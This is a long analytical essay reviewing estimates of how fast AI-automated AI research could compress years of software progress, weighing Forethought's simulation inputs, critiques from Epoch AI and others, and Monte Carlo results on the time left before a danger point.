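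This is a serious challenge to Forethought's estimate, but the two numbers measure different things. Ho and Whitfill's company-based figure leaves out the extra value of smarter AI and most improvements made after the main training run. Forethought's adjustments for these two factors multiply r by 2.9, which would raise Ho and Whitfill's figure to about 0.9. The budget shares are uncertain too. They measure labour's contribution only if companies buy the best mix of people and chips in a competitive market, which Nvidia's dominance of AI chips makes doubtful. OpenAI also learns from academic research, which its staff numbers don't include. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, counting it would raise r.

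### Improvements that depend on scale

Past estimates of r may also give researchers credit for gains that came from larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power to reach the same performance in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued up to 10^23 operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold.

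Most of this gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data used to train it. If researchers had invented nothing else and companies had only trained larger models, measured efficiency would still have risen every year, and the usual calculation would have attributed the rise to research. On a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would disappear. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason r could be lower in a software explosion than the historical data suggests.

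It is hard to know how much lower. The largest run in the experiment used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. More recently, AI improved during a year when training runs grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better data accounts for much of the rest. In one early example, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing power.

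AI might keep improving data without more chips, which would help sustain an explosion. But estimates of r based on counts of research papers leave out the work on data, on which AI companies now spend billions of dollars. If the effort going into data has grown faster than the number of papers, r is lower than those estimates.

The essay also gives a reason to raise some earlier estimates of r. They assumed that language-model software improved about threefold a year, while the essay's best guess is tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, the faster rate would roughly double r, raising Ho and Whitfill's company-based figure, for example, from about 0.3 to 0.7. But progress may have sped up only recently, in which case applying the new rate to earlier years would exaggerate the returns. On balance, the essay concludes that a software explosion is still possible, but less likely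 than its author thought before examining the evidence.

Chan and colleagues give two other reasons r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out fine-tuning and scaffolding, which Forethought tries to add back. And a very capable researcher may do things that no number of mediocre ones could, so improvements in ability could be worth more than they are in the models. They also note that nobody has measured r using how efficiently trained models run, which matters most directly for the size of an AI workforce. The estimates use training efficiency instead, and the returns to research could be quite different for the two.

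### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

All the corrections for computing power so far keep the simulation's assumption that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, is 1. If it is exactly 1, r stays at 1.2, using Davidson and Houlden's central values for λ and β and leaving aside the limits of software. With any higher elasticity, r would rise towards 2.4 as the AI workforce grows, and with any lower one it would fall towards zero.

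Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of the two that gets the research done. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using far more of it per employee, the two must be good substitutes. The data showed this pattern, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

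Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing power as such. Better software doesn't let a company run more of these experiments, because it makes them and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. As models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with staff. Under this assumption, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software advances, which they consider implausible.

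The data don't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and some of the inputs are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, which put research at a third of the amount used for training, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, even though the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to that number. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it described AI research correctly, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result. Instead, the result fell from 2.58 to about zero.

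Davidson had replied to this kind of argument earlier in 2025, in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, which prompted Whitfill and Wu's study. Sceptics had pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and the two inputs were equally important today, even unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson thinks a maximum below tenfold is implausible. He argues that an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the training process, while a washing-machine factory offers few similar opportunities. The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

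Even this range leaves acceleration in doubt. Davidson argues that an elasticity of 0.83 would make little difference early in an explosion, but his argument is about the speed of progress, not whether it accelerates. ASARA multiplies research labour by 900 while computing power stays the same. With the simulation's central values, and with labour and computing power equally important beforehand, any elasticity below about 0.95 would put r below 1 as soon as ASARA is deployed. At 0.83, r would start at about 0.5. Progress could still be much faster than today because of the initial speed-up, but it would slow down after that.

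Davidson disputes the argument that large experiments limit progress. He says that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer large experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. One reader replied that an individual company could have kept up its own experiments by spending more on computing power. In the same discussion, Davidson accepted that another argument on his side, that companies still value extra staff after an enormous increase in computing power, is weaker against the objection about large experiments.

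His other answer is that researchers could learn from smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson at Forethought note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But an OpenAI researcher quoted in the Epoch AI essay says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate would not be enough. If researchers could always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, they could run a thousand times as many, but that number would stay the same as software improved. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

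After weighing these arguments, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI essay gives a roughly 15% chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year. Forethought would count this as five years of progress, so both estimates are for a larger explosion than the three-year threshold requires.

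### Outside the range of past experience

Much of this uncertainty would remain even with more years of the same data. Economic studies of substitution often cover a period or a group of firms in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but ASARA would change it by a factor of 900 at once. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the equations behind r, which economists have tested mostly against growth of a few percent a year. The equations also don't allow for problems that have to be solved in order, however many researchers there are.

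The historical record also covers only human researchers. Their number has grown enormously, but their intelligence and speed of thought have not changed as AI's would. Comparing headcounts with software efficiency therefore can't show how much a smarter workforce would help, and Forethought's estimate relies on that contribution to keep r above 1.

Experiments could test some of the assumptions directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring the gains from better data and better algorithms separately. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI that does research.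 The most informative tests would need training runs as large as those for leading models, which only a few developers can afford.

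## Expert judgement on the first speed-up and the room left for improvement

The record of past research helps to estimate r, but there is no such record for two other inputs the simulation needs, the initial speed-up and how far AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought estimated both mostly from the judgement of people who work in AI or study it.

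The initial speed-up matters more for how much time people would have, because in the median case it accounts for most of the compression.

### Five researchers imagine an automated company

The most direct estimates come from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024 and published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers described a company with the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden later used to define ASARA. They first asked each researcher to recall a project that had taken at least a month and estimate how much faster this company would have finished it. Then they asked how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years.

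The researchers thought overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. The geometric mean of their answers, an average suited to multiples, was 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert a fivefold speed-up in overall progress into a tenfold speed-up in software.

The conversion slightly overstates the answer because the researchers considered a scenario in which computing power kept growing at its recent rate. Computing power would still have contributed its half of the old pace, so software progress would have had to become nine times as fast, rather than ten. A more serious difference is that a company with more chips each year can run more experiments. The simulation holds computing power fixed, so the researchers were estimating the speed-up under easier conditions than the simulation's.

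The interviewers also asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs or more experiments at small scale. When Davidson and Houlden combined these answers, the geometric mean rose to 14, or 28 for software alone. The same five people gave estimates almost three times as high when they considered the sources one by one. They may have overlooked some sources when asked for a single number. The combined figure may also count some gains twice, since an AI that chooses better experiments wastes less time on misguided ones.

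Most of the researchers expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for computing power, so extra thinking would not speed up research enormously. They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Others expected large gains because AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and because a few experiments may be far more valuable than the rest, so choosing slightly better could help a lot.

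Small experiments seemed easier to speed up than large ones, because most of the time they take is spent writing code. But some methods work only with large models. One researcher cited training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another pointed out that fine-tuning uses little computing power, so a company with abundant AI labour could make many more specialised models.

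Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The five also had little experience of automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, ten months after the interviews.

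### Other routes to an estimate

AI 2027 estimates that a workforce the size of ASARA would make software progress 21 times as fast. If a company adds a huge number of AI researchers but no chips, each of them has much less computing power to work with. The estimate therefore draws on the answers of human AI researchers, who said their work would be about 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. It also depends on a few other assumptions.

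AI 2027's estimate of a 21-fold speed-up depends mostly on assumptions other than the interview answer. Suppose every further tenfold cut in computing power also made research 40% slower. A researcher with one 900th of the computing power would still work at about 22% of the old pace, and 900 times as much labour would then speed up progress about 200-fold. The remaining reduction, from 200 to 21, is almost tenfold and has to come from the other assumptions.

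In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) also estimate how much particular kinds of AI would speed up software progress. Their "superhuman coder" matches the best human programmer at AI research tasks, completes them 30 times as fast and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. They guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster but overall software progress only five times faster, because the company would still have to wait for experiments, and human scientists would still have to choose them and interpret the results. Their "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human at the whole job, and they estimate that it would make software progress 25 times as fast.

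ASARA falls between the two. It does all the research, but with the ability of an average researcher at the company rather than the best one. Davidson and Houlden think it is probably closer to the superhuman coder. The difference between average and best could matter a great deal. In a survey that Davidson cites in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, eight AI researchers guessed that a company would progress about six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they were all as good as its median one.

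Davidson and Houlden also quote a much higher AI 2027 figure, 417, for the superhuman AI researcher. It comes from adding up specific gains, such as smaller experiments and less wasted computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's final figure of 25 combines this method with two others and relies mostly on surveys. The first figure is about 17 times the second, which suggests that lists of specific gains can't support a precise estimate.

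The AI 2027 team has since replaced this forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, predicts that coding will be fully automated about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the team now expects smaller speed-ups before AI research is fully automated. This doesn't directly change the estimate for ASARA, but the team's views changed considerably in eight months.

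### The economic formula

Davidson and Houlden's last method is a calculation that treats ASARA's 30 copies of each researcher separately from its 30-fold faster thinking, because crowding affects only the copies.

Labour accounts for half of software progress in the formula, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies adds less because the crowding exponent of 0.6 also applies, which gives 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Multiplying 5.5 by 2.8 gives a total speed-up of about 15.

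The main simulation applies the crowding penalty to all research labour, however the company obtains it. Under its equations, the 900-fold increase gives a speed-up of 900^0.3, or about 7.7. Across the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible for the exponent p, from 0.15 to 0.6, the speed-up would vary from about 3 to about 60.

Both calculations assume that labour and computing power substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.83, the low end of the range Davidson thinks most likely, the simulation's equations would give a speed-up of about 4 instead of 7.7. If the elasticity is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, extra labour would hardly speed up research.

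Another way to test these figures, suggested by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, is to imagine the reverse and ask how much more slowly an AI company would progress if it had a thirtieth of its researchers and they all thought a thirtieth as fast. Anyone who expects a drastic slowdown has some reason to expect a large speed-up from ASARA. Chan and colleagues similarly think progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they were a tenth as fast. The simulation's central values imply that progress would only halve, so people who expect a dramatic slowdown may find Davidson and Houlden's p too low.

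But losing researchers could slow progress much more than adding them would speed it up. With an elasticity of 0.83, dividing research labour by 900 would make progress about 15 times slower, while multiplying it by 900 would make progress only four times faster. This is because a shortage of either researchers or chips limits how much the other can contribute. The thought experiment therefore supports a large speed-up only if today's companies are still short of researchers relative to chips.

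### Why Forethought chose eight

Most of these methods give a speed-up above 10, but Davidson and Houlden at Forethought chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which they say is deliberately conservative. Their main reason is that less capable AI would already have found some of the easier improvements, so ASARA would have less effect than a comparison with 2024 suggests. They don't calculate how much less, so the reduction is another judgement.

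The distribution for the speed-up is log-uniform, like the one for r. It implies about a 42% chance that the speed-up is at least 10, which is the lower of the two estimates from the five interviews, and about a 27% chance that it is at least 15, which is the result of the economic formula.

The initial speed-up sets the length of the first software doubling, and every later doubling lengthens or shortens in proportion, so a speed-up twice as large halves the time to any given amount of progress. The table applies each estimate of the initial speed-up to the median case, leaving everything else the same.

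| Basis for the estimate | Initial speed-up in software | Time to three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's lower bound | 2 | 29 months |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | 5 | 12 months |
| Forethought's median | 8 | 7 months |
| Five interviews, overall estimate | 10 | 6 months |
| Economic formula | 15 | 4 months |
| AI 2027, a tenth of the computing power | 21 | 3 months |
| AI 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 2 months |
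| Five interviews, separate sources | 28 | 2 months |
| Forethought's upper bound | 32 | 2 months |

The estimates above 8 are not independent evidence for a shorter window. The survey results come from small groups of AI researchers, and most of the methods assume a similar, enormous increase in labour. Taken at face value, the estimates still imply that three years of progress would take two to six months rather than seven months.

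### How large the AI workforce would be

Davidson and Houlden derive a figure close to the 900-fold increase from estimates of computing power. They suppose that the company trains ASARA with about 10^21 arithmetic operations per second and later uses the same chips to run it. They estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, and assume that ASARA needs about as much computing power as a brain to do the same research. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a million human equivalents. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is roughly 30 copies of each, thinking 30 times as fast.

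Chan and colleagues give a higher range of 2 million to 200 million researcher-equivalents, or 2,000 to 200,000 for each of 1,000 human researchers. The low end is about twice Davidson and Houlden's assumption, and the high end is more than 200 times it. The gap would be smaller if the company had several thousand researchers, since their 900-fold increase would give it several million researcher-equivalents.

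This disagreement affects the window less than its size suggests. In the simulation's equations, Chan and colleagues' low estimate would give a speed-up of about 10 and their high estimate about 39, compared with 7.7 for a 900-fold increase. A hundredfold difference in the workforce makes only a fourfold difference in the pace, because of crowding and the fixed supply of chips. The difference in pace is even smaller if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

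A company might also be unwilling to use the whole workforce for research. Chan and colleagues count all the text that OpenAI can generate, including what it now sells to customers. To put all of those AIs on research, OpenAI would have to stop serving the customers who pay for its chips.

The measured length of the explosion also depends on how much AI must increase research labour to count as ASARA. A lower threshold sets an earlier starting point, so the same events span a longer period. Davidson and Houlden considered a threshold of only a tenfold increase. The explosion would then begin slowly and might build up over several years, during which the growing supply of chips, which the simulation ignores, would speed it up. They also considered a 100,000-fold increase, but a company could probably reach that level only after much of the explosion had already happened.

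### Comparing AI with the human brain

Software can't improve forever, however fast it improves at first. No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. To estimate how much room for improvement would be left, Davidson and Houlden at Forethought compare ASARA's training with a human brain's learning, then ask how much better a system could learn than a brain does.

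Davidson and Houlden multiply the brain's 10^15 operations per second by the roughly one billion seconds in 30 years, which gives about 10^24 operations for a lifetime of learning. They assume that a company trains ASARA, an AI system that can fully automate AI research, with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. If ASARA then matches a human expert while using as much computing power as a brain, its training was 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Software could therefore improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching the efficiency of human learning. Both numbers are very uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

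The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn. Some of the brain's efficiency may depend on that inheritance, and AI researchers would have to find another way to provide an equivalent. The brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but the gap may be harder to close than the arithmetic suggests.

### Improving on the brain

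The second part of the estimate is much more speculative. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a learning system could outperform the brain and guess how much each could improve training efficiency.

| Source of improvement | Assumed gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
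| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the variation between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied together | 7,000 to 90 trillion times | 4 to 14 |

**More data.** The largest item depends on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind finding about how best to divide computing power between a language model's size and the amount of data. A model should train on about 20 tokens, or pieces of data, for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters. A person who takes in one piece of data per second receives only about a billion in 30 years, two million times fewer than the rule would require. The researcher Tamay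 Besiroglu calculated that a model with the brain's performance, trained in the Chinchilla proportions, would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing power. But Chinchilla describes artificial networks, and the best proportions for a brain could be completely different.

AI could learn from more relevant and better data than people do. Even an expert in machine learning spends at most about eight hours a day learning things that help with AI research, while AI could do so all day. This alone gives the lower figure of three. People also learn faster from an outstanding teacher than from a poor one, and AI could prepare even better material than an outstanding teacher's, including demonstrations by superhuman systems.

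AI training faces fewer physical constraints than learning in the brain. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to what is happening nearby. AI training can adjust every part of a network at once and use the same parameters in several places. But chips have constraints too, such as how quickly they can move data in and out of memory. The brain's hardware and software also evolved together, an advantage that a software explosion would lack because it would have to use existing chips.

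**Human variation and better algorithms.** Some people learn much more easily than others. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best genetic variants, and extending the same kinds of change, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They roughly equate 30 points with a doubling of computing power, so 100 points would correspond to a tenfold increase. Evolution also gets stuck with poor designs, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. The genome can hold only about a billion bits of instructions for building a brain, while AI could write far longer and more complicated learning algorithms.

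Copies of an AI could coordinate better than people by exchanging their internal representations directly instead of putting their thoughts into words. This might make large teams of them much more capable.

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders of magnitude seemed extremely high and suspected that their list counted some gains twice, so they reduced the upper end to 10. For example, an AI that learns for 24 hours a day instead of eight sees both more data and more relevant data, so part of the gain appears in both of the first two rows. Better algorithms and freedom from the brain's physical constraints may also overlap.

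Another reason to lower the upper end is that all seven factors are extremely unlikely to be as large as possible. If they were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there would be a 90% chance that their product was between about 6.5 and 11 orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, the lower end of four is too low. But the factors may not be independent, because one mistaken belief about how brains learn could affect several of the guesses.

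Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between ASARA and the effective limits. Since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, Davidson and Houlden translate this into 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. If effective compute has instead been growing thirtyfold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate of software progress would imply, the same range would equal only about 4 to 11 years of progress, though each year would bring a larger improvement.

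### How much the distance matters

The distance to the limits of software affects progress long before software reaches them, because the simulation lowers r along the way. The size of the effect on the window depends on the chosen threshold. With the other inputs at their central values, three years of progress take about nine months if the limits are six years of progress away, about seven months if they are 11 years away, and slightly less than seven months if they are 16 years away.

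Six years of progress would take about 26 months if the limits of software are 11 years of progress away, but only about 15 months if they are 16 years away. If the limits are just six years away, software would have to reach them, and progress would almost stop before it did.

### Whether 16 orders of magnitude is enough

The estimate has little historical support. Forethought notes that Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and didn't find a much larger gain over any period. Even the estimate's lower bound of six orders of magnitude would be a gain ten thousand times as large.

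Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has written with Davidson on other subjects, pointed out in an online comment that this comparison may be misleading. Epoch AI measured how much less computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas Davidson and Houlden's limits concern how much more ability could come from a fixed amount of computing power. The first kind of improvement runs out sooner, because at some point there is too little computing power left to train a useful model. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument against a high upper bound.

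Gains of the second kind are harder to measure. Davidson suggested finding the best model people could train today with the computing power used for GPT-2, then estimating how much computing power it would have taken to match that model with 2019 methods. He knew of no data on this. The extrapolated 20,000-fold advantage of transformers over LSTMs gives some idea of how large such gains could be.

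Finnveden also argued for a much wider range. In the original paper, Davidson and Houlden had multiplied the high estimates and got 12 orders of magnitude, but Finnveden found that the correct total was 14. Davidson corrected the total but kept the upper end of the range at 10, so he now reduces it by four orders of magnitude instead of two. Finnveden wasn't convinced that 14 was too high, because people have few reference points for what arbitrarily advanced technology could achieve. He pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, although he admitted that he had picked a favourable example.

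Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, while the second part of his estimate starts from the brain. He compared the brain's energy efficiency with a physical limit. A brain does about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, would allow about 3 × 10^19. That leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement, or more with reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Six is well below 14, but this estimate is for the energy used by hardware, and there is no particular reason why learning algorithms should have the same room for improvement.

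To see how much the disagreement matters, Davidson raised the upper end of his range for improvement beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one year hardly changed. The chance of compressing ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%, and the chance of compressing 15 years into four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. He thought the wider range was reasonable, though 16 still seemed too high.

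Another reader asked why better data could improve learning 300-fold but not 3,000-fold or three-million-fold. Davidson said he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain and had others review the results. He called the figure for fundamentally better algorithms especially ungrounded, and accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulation's range. He still thought the guesses were informative, because the experts might have found no large improvements beyond the brain but found several. He also thought a week of further interviews and research could improve the estimate substantially.

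### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop progress first

Even if software could in principle improve by 16 orders of magnitude, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never find most of those improvements. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that an explosion would probably end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement.

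They accept that if research effort were all that mattered, a software explosion would be about as likely as not. But they think progress also needs data from experiments, and that effort and experiments complement each other. They point out that, of the fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each growing about three- to fourfold a year. This is what one would expect if experiments drive progress, though it could be a coincidence.

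Erdil and Barnett have no measurement of how well labour can replace experiments in AI research, so they borrow the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7. They argue that an elasticity this low would make an explosion fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. They don't show the calculation, and Davidson wasn't sure how they had arrived at the figure.

Davidson and Houlden's equations give a similar result if the elasticity is 0.7 and the other inputs keep their central values. The 900-fold increase in labour then makes software progress only about 2.6 times as fast. Progress slows from there because improvements keep getting harder to find and the growing AI workforce, already short of experiments, adds very little. By the time training efficiency has improved about eightfold, software progress is back to its old pace. Without more chips, three years' worth of overall progress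 would take decades, so there would be little or no intelligence explosion.

A less severe shortage would also end the explosion early. With an elasticity of 0.83, software progress would return to its old pace after training efficiency had improved roughly 50-fold, which is less than two orders of magnitude. In both cases, progress would slow down long before software got close to its effective limits, so it makes no difference whether those limits are six orders of magnitude away or 16.

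To support their argument, Erdil and Barnett note that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion of scientific progress. This is weak evidence about ASARA, because these tools left some of the work to people, who can hold up the rest, whereas ASARA would do all of it. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this history doesn't directly show how well research effort can replace experiments. They describe their evidence as low in quality and can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

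In Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives two further reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. One concerns how long substitution takes. Economists tend to find that labour and capital substitute for each other more easily over long periods. Charles Jones, an economist, has suggested that this happens because people invent new methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly received thousands of extra workers would have little for them to do at first, but it might reorganise around them over the years. Davidson thinks AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks because they would work much faster than people.

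Davidson also argues that AI can improve in several ways, and needs only one that doesn't depend heavily on large experiments. Besides running smaller or better-designed experiments, a company might build better tools around existing models or have its AIs generate training data. An elasticity below 1 implies that the weakest part of the research process limits overall progress, but Davidson thinks a company would move its researchers to whichever approach was working best.

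That is a good reason to expect AI research to be more flexible than a factory, but to produce three years of progress, the best approach would have to keep working over a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Gains from better tools may run out before then, and a company still has to run experiments to find out whether the training data its AIs generate improves the next model.

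## What the simulations say about the time left

In the median run of a model by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, software makes three years of progress in about seven months. Every input to that run is uncertain, so a single run isn't enough to estimate how likely a much shorter or longer period is. Davidson and Houlden therefore used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, runs the model, records the outcome and repeats the process many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is the model's estimate of that outcome's probability.

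### Random draws from four ranges

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden draw each input independently from its own log-uniform distribution, which probably makes the very fastest runs too rare. If extra research labour is very useful, ASARA should bring a large initial speed-up, and later growth in the AI workforce should also help a lot. But the simulation can pair a speed-up of 32 with a p of 0.15, even though its own equations imply a speed-up of only about 3 at that p.

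In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of progress within a twelve-month period, and in 18% it produced at least ten years. Davidson and Houlden also counted how often the same amounts of progress fitted into four months. The table compares their results with the share of runs that already have the required pace on the day the company deploys ASARA. That share follows from the range for the initial speed-up.

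| Progress from software alone | Software pace needed, relative to 2020–2024 | Runs that start at that pace | Runs that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in four months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

The feedback loop makes almost no difference to the one-year results, because the runs in which it speeds progress up are nearly offset by those in which progress slows as improvements get harder to find. The headline figures of roughly 60% and 20% are therefore close to what the initial speed-up would give by itself, and Davidson and Houlden based that input mostly on expert judgement. Feedback matters much more over four months. No run starts fast enough to make ten years of progress in that time, but 12% accelerate enough to do so.

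Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the exact percentages. They mainly conclude that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past and might be more than ten times as fast. Ten years of progress in one year would require software to start more than ten orders of magnitude from its limits, and returns to research to stay favourable until software was close to them. They think it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold. Thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of software improvement, almost twice the largest distance to the limits in their range, or a new kind of AI that improves without much more effective compute.

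### From a compressed year to a window

If AI becomes dangerous after three years' worth of progress beyond full automation of AI research, Forethought's results imply about a 60% chance that software improvements reach that point within a year. If the danger point is ten years' worth of progress away, the chance is about 20%.

Both figures are slightly too high if the year begins when the company deploys ASARA, because they count the fastest twelve months of each run. Davidson and Houlden don't report how long each run takes from deployment, but their equations give an approximate answer. The figures below come from varying the initial speed-up and r across their full ranges while keeping the other two inputs at their central values. This shortcut gives about a 57% chance of three years of progress within some twelve-month period and about a 44% chance within some four-month period, close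 to the full simulation's 57% and 41%.

| Time since the deployment of ASARA | Approximate chance that software has made three years of progress |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 10 months | 49% |
| 1 year | 54% |
| 2 years | 65% |

The chance for the first year is only slightly below the headline figure, but the chance of three years of progress in the first four months is much lower than 41%, because many of the runs that fit that much progress into four months start more slowly. People would therefore have somewhat more time at the beginning of such an explosion than the four-month result suggests, and less later on.

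The middle of this distribution is about ten months, compared with seven months for the median run. Varying r lengthens the typical window because a low r can add years to it, while a high r can shorten it by only a few months.

The result also depends heavily on where the range for r is centred. A larger correction for the fixed supply of experiments would give a central value of 0.8, and the chance of three years of progress in the first year would then fall from 54% to about 36%.

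### The runs that take longer

Some runs that miss the one-year mark still involve much faster progress than today's. With an r of 0.8 and an initial speed-up of 8, software makes three years of progress in a little over two years, and most of the change comes early, before progress slows much. With an r of 0.6 and the same speed-up, three years of progress takes more than a decade, which would hardly count as an explosion even though the first months would feel like one.

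The remaining probability leaves out some ways an explosion could fail to happen. Forethought notes that the simulation assumes smooth trends, so it has no runs in which the current approach to AI stops working shortly after ASARA arrives or superhuman AI discovers a radically better one. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect the simulation to understate the chance of both very slow and very fast outcomes. Every run also assumes that research labour can replace experiments fairly easily, and if it can't, a slow outcome is more likely than the simulation suggests.

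Growing computing power would shorten many of the slow runs. If it kept its old pace, it would add half a year of progress every year, so in the first year software would have to supply only two and a half of the three years needed. This alone raises the chance of reaching the threshold in the first year from about 54% to 59%. The true effect would be larger, since new chips would also let researchers run more experiments. At that pace, chips alone would deliver three years of progress in six years, so the window could last no longer than that even if software stopped improving.

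By contrast, if a company paused its research for six months before AI reached the danger point, the window would be six months longer. The gain might be smaller if chips kept accumulating during the pause, because research would restart with more computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists both pauses at set levels of capability and monthly limits on capability gains among the possible restrictions. If a government held overall progress to three times its old pace, a danger point three years away at the old pace would take at least a year to reach, whatever the value of r.

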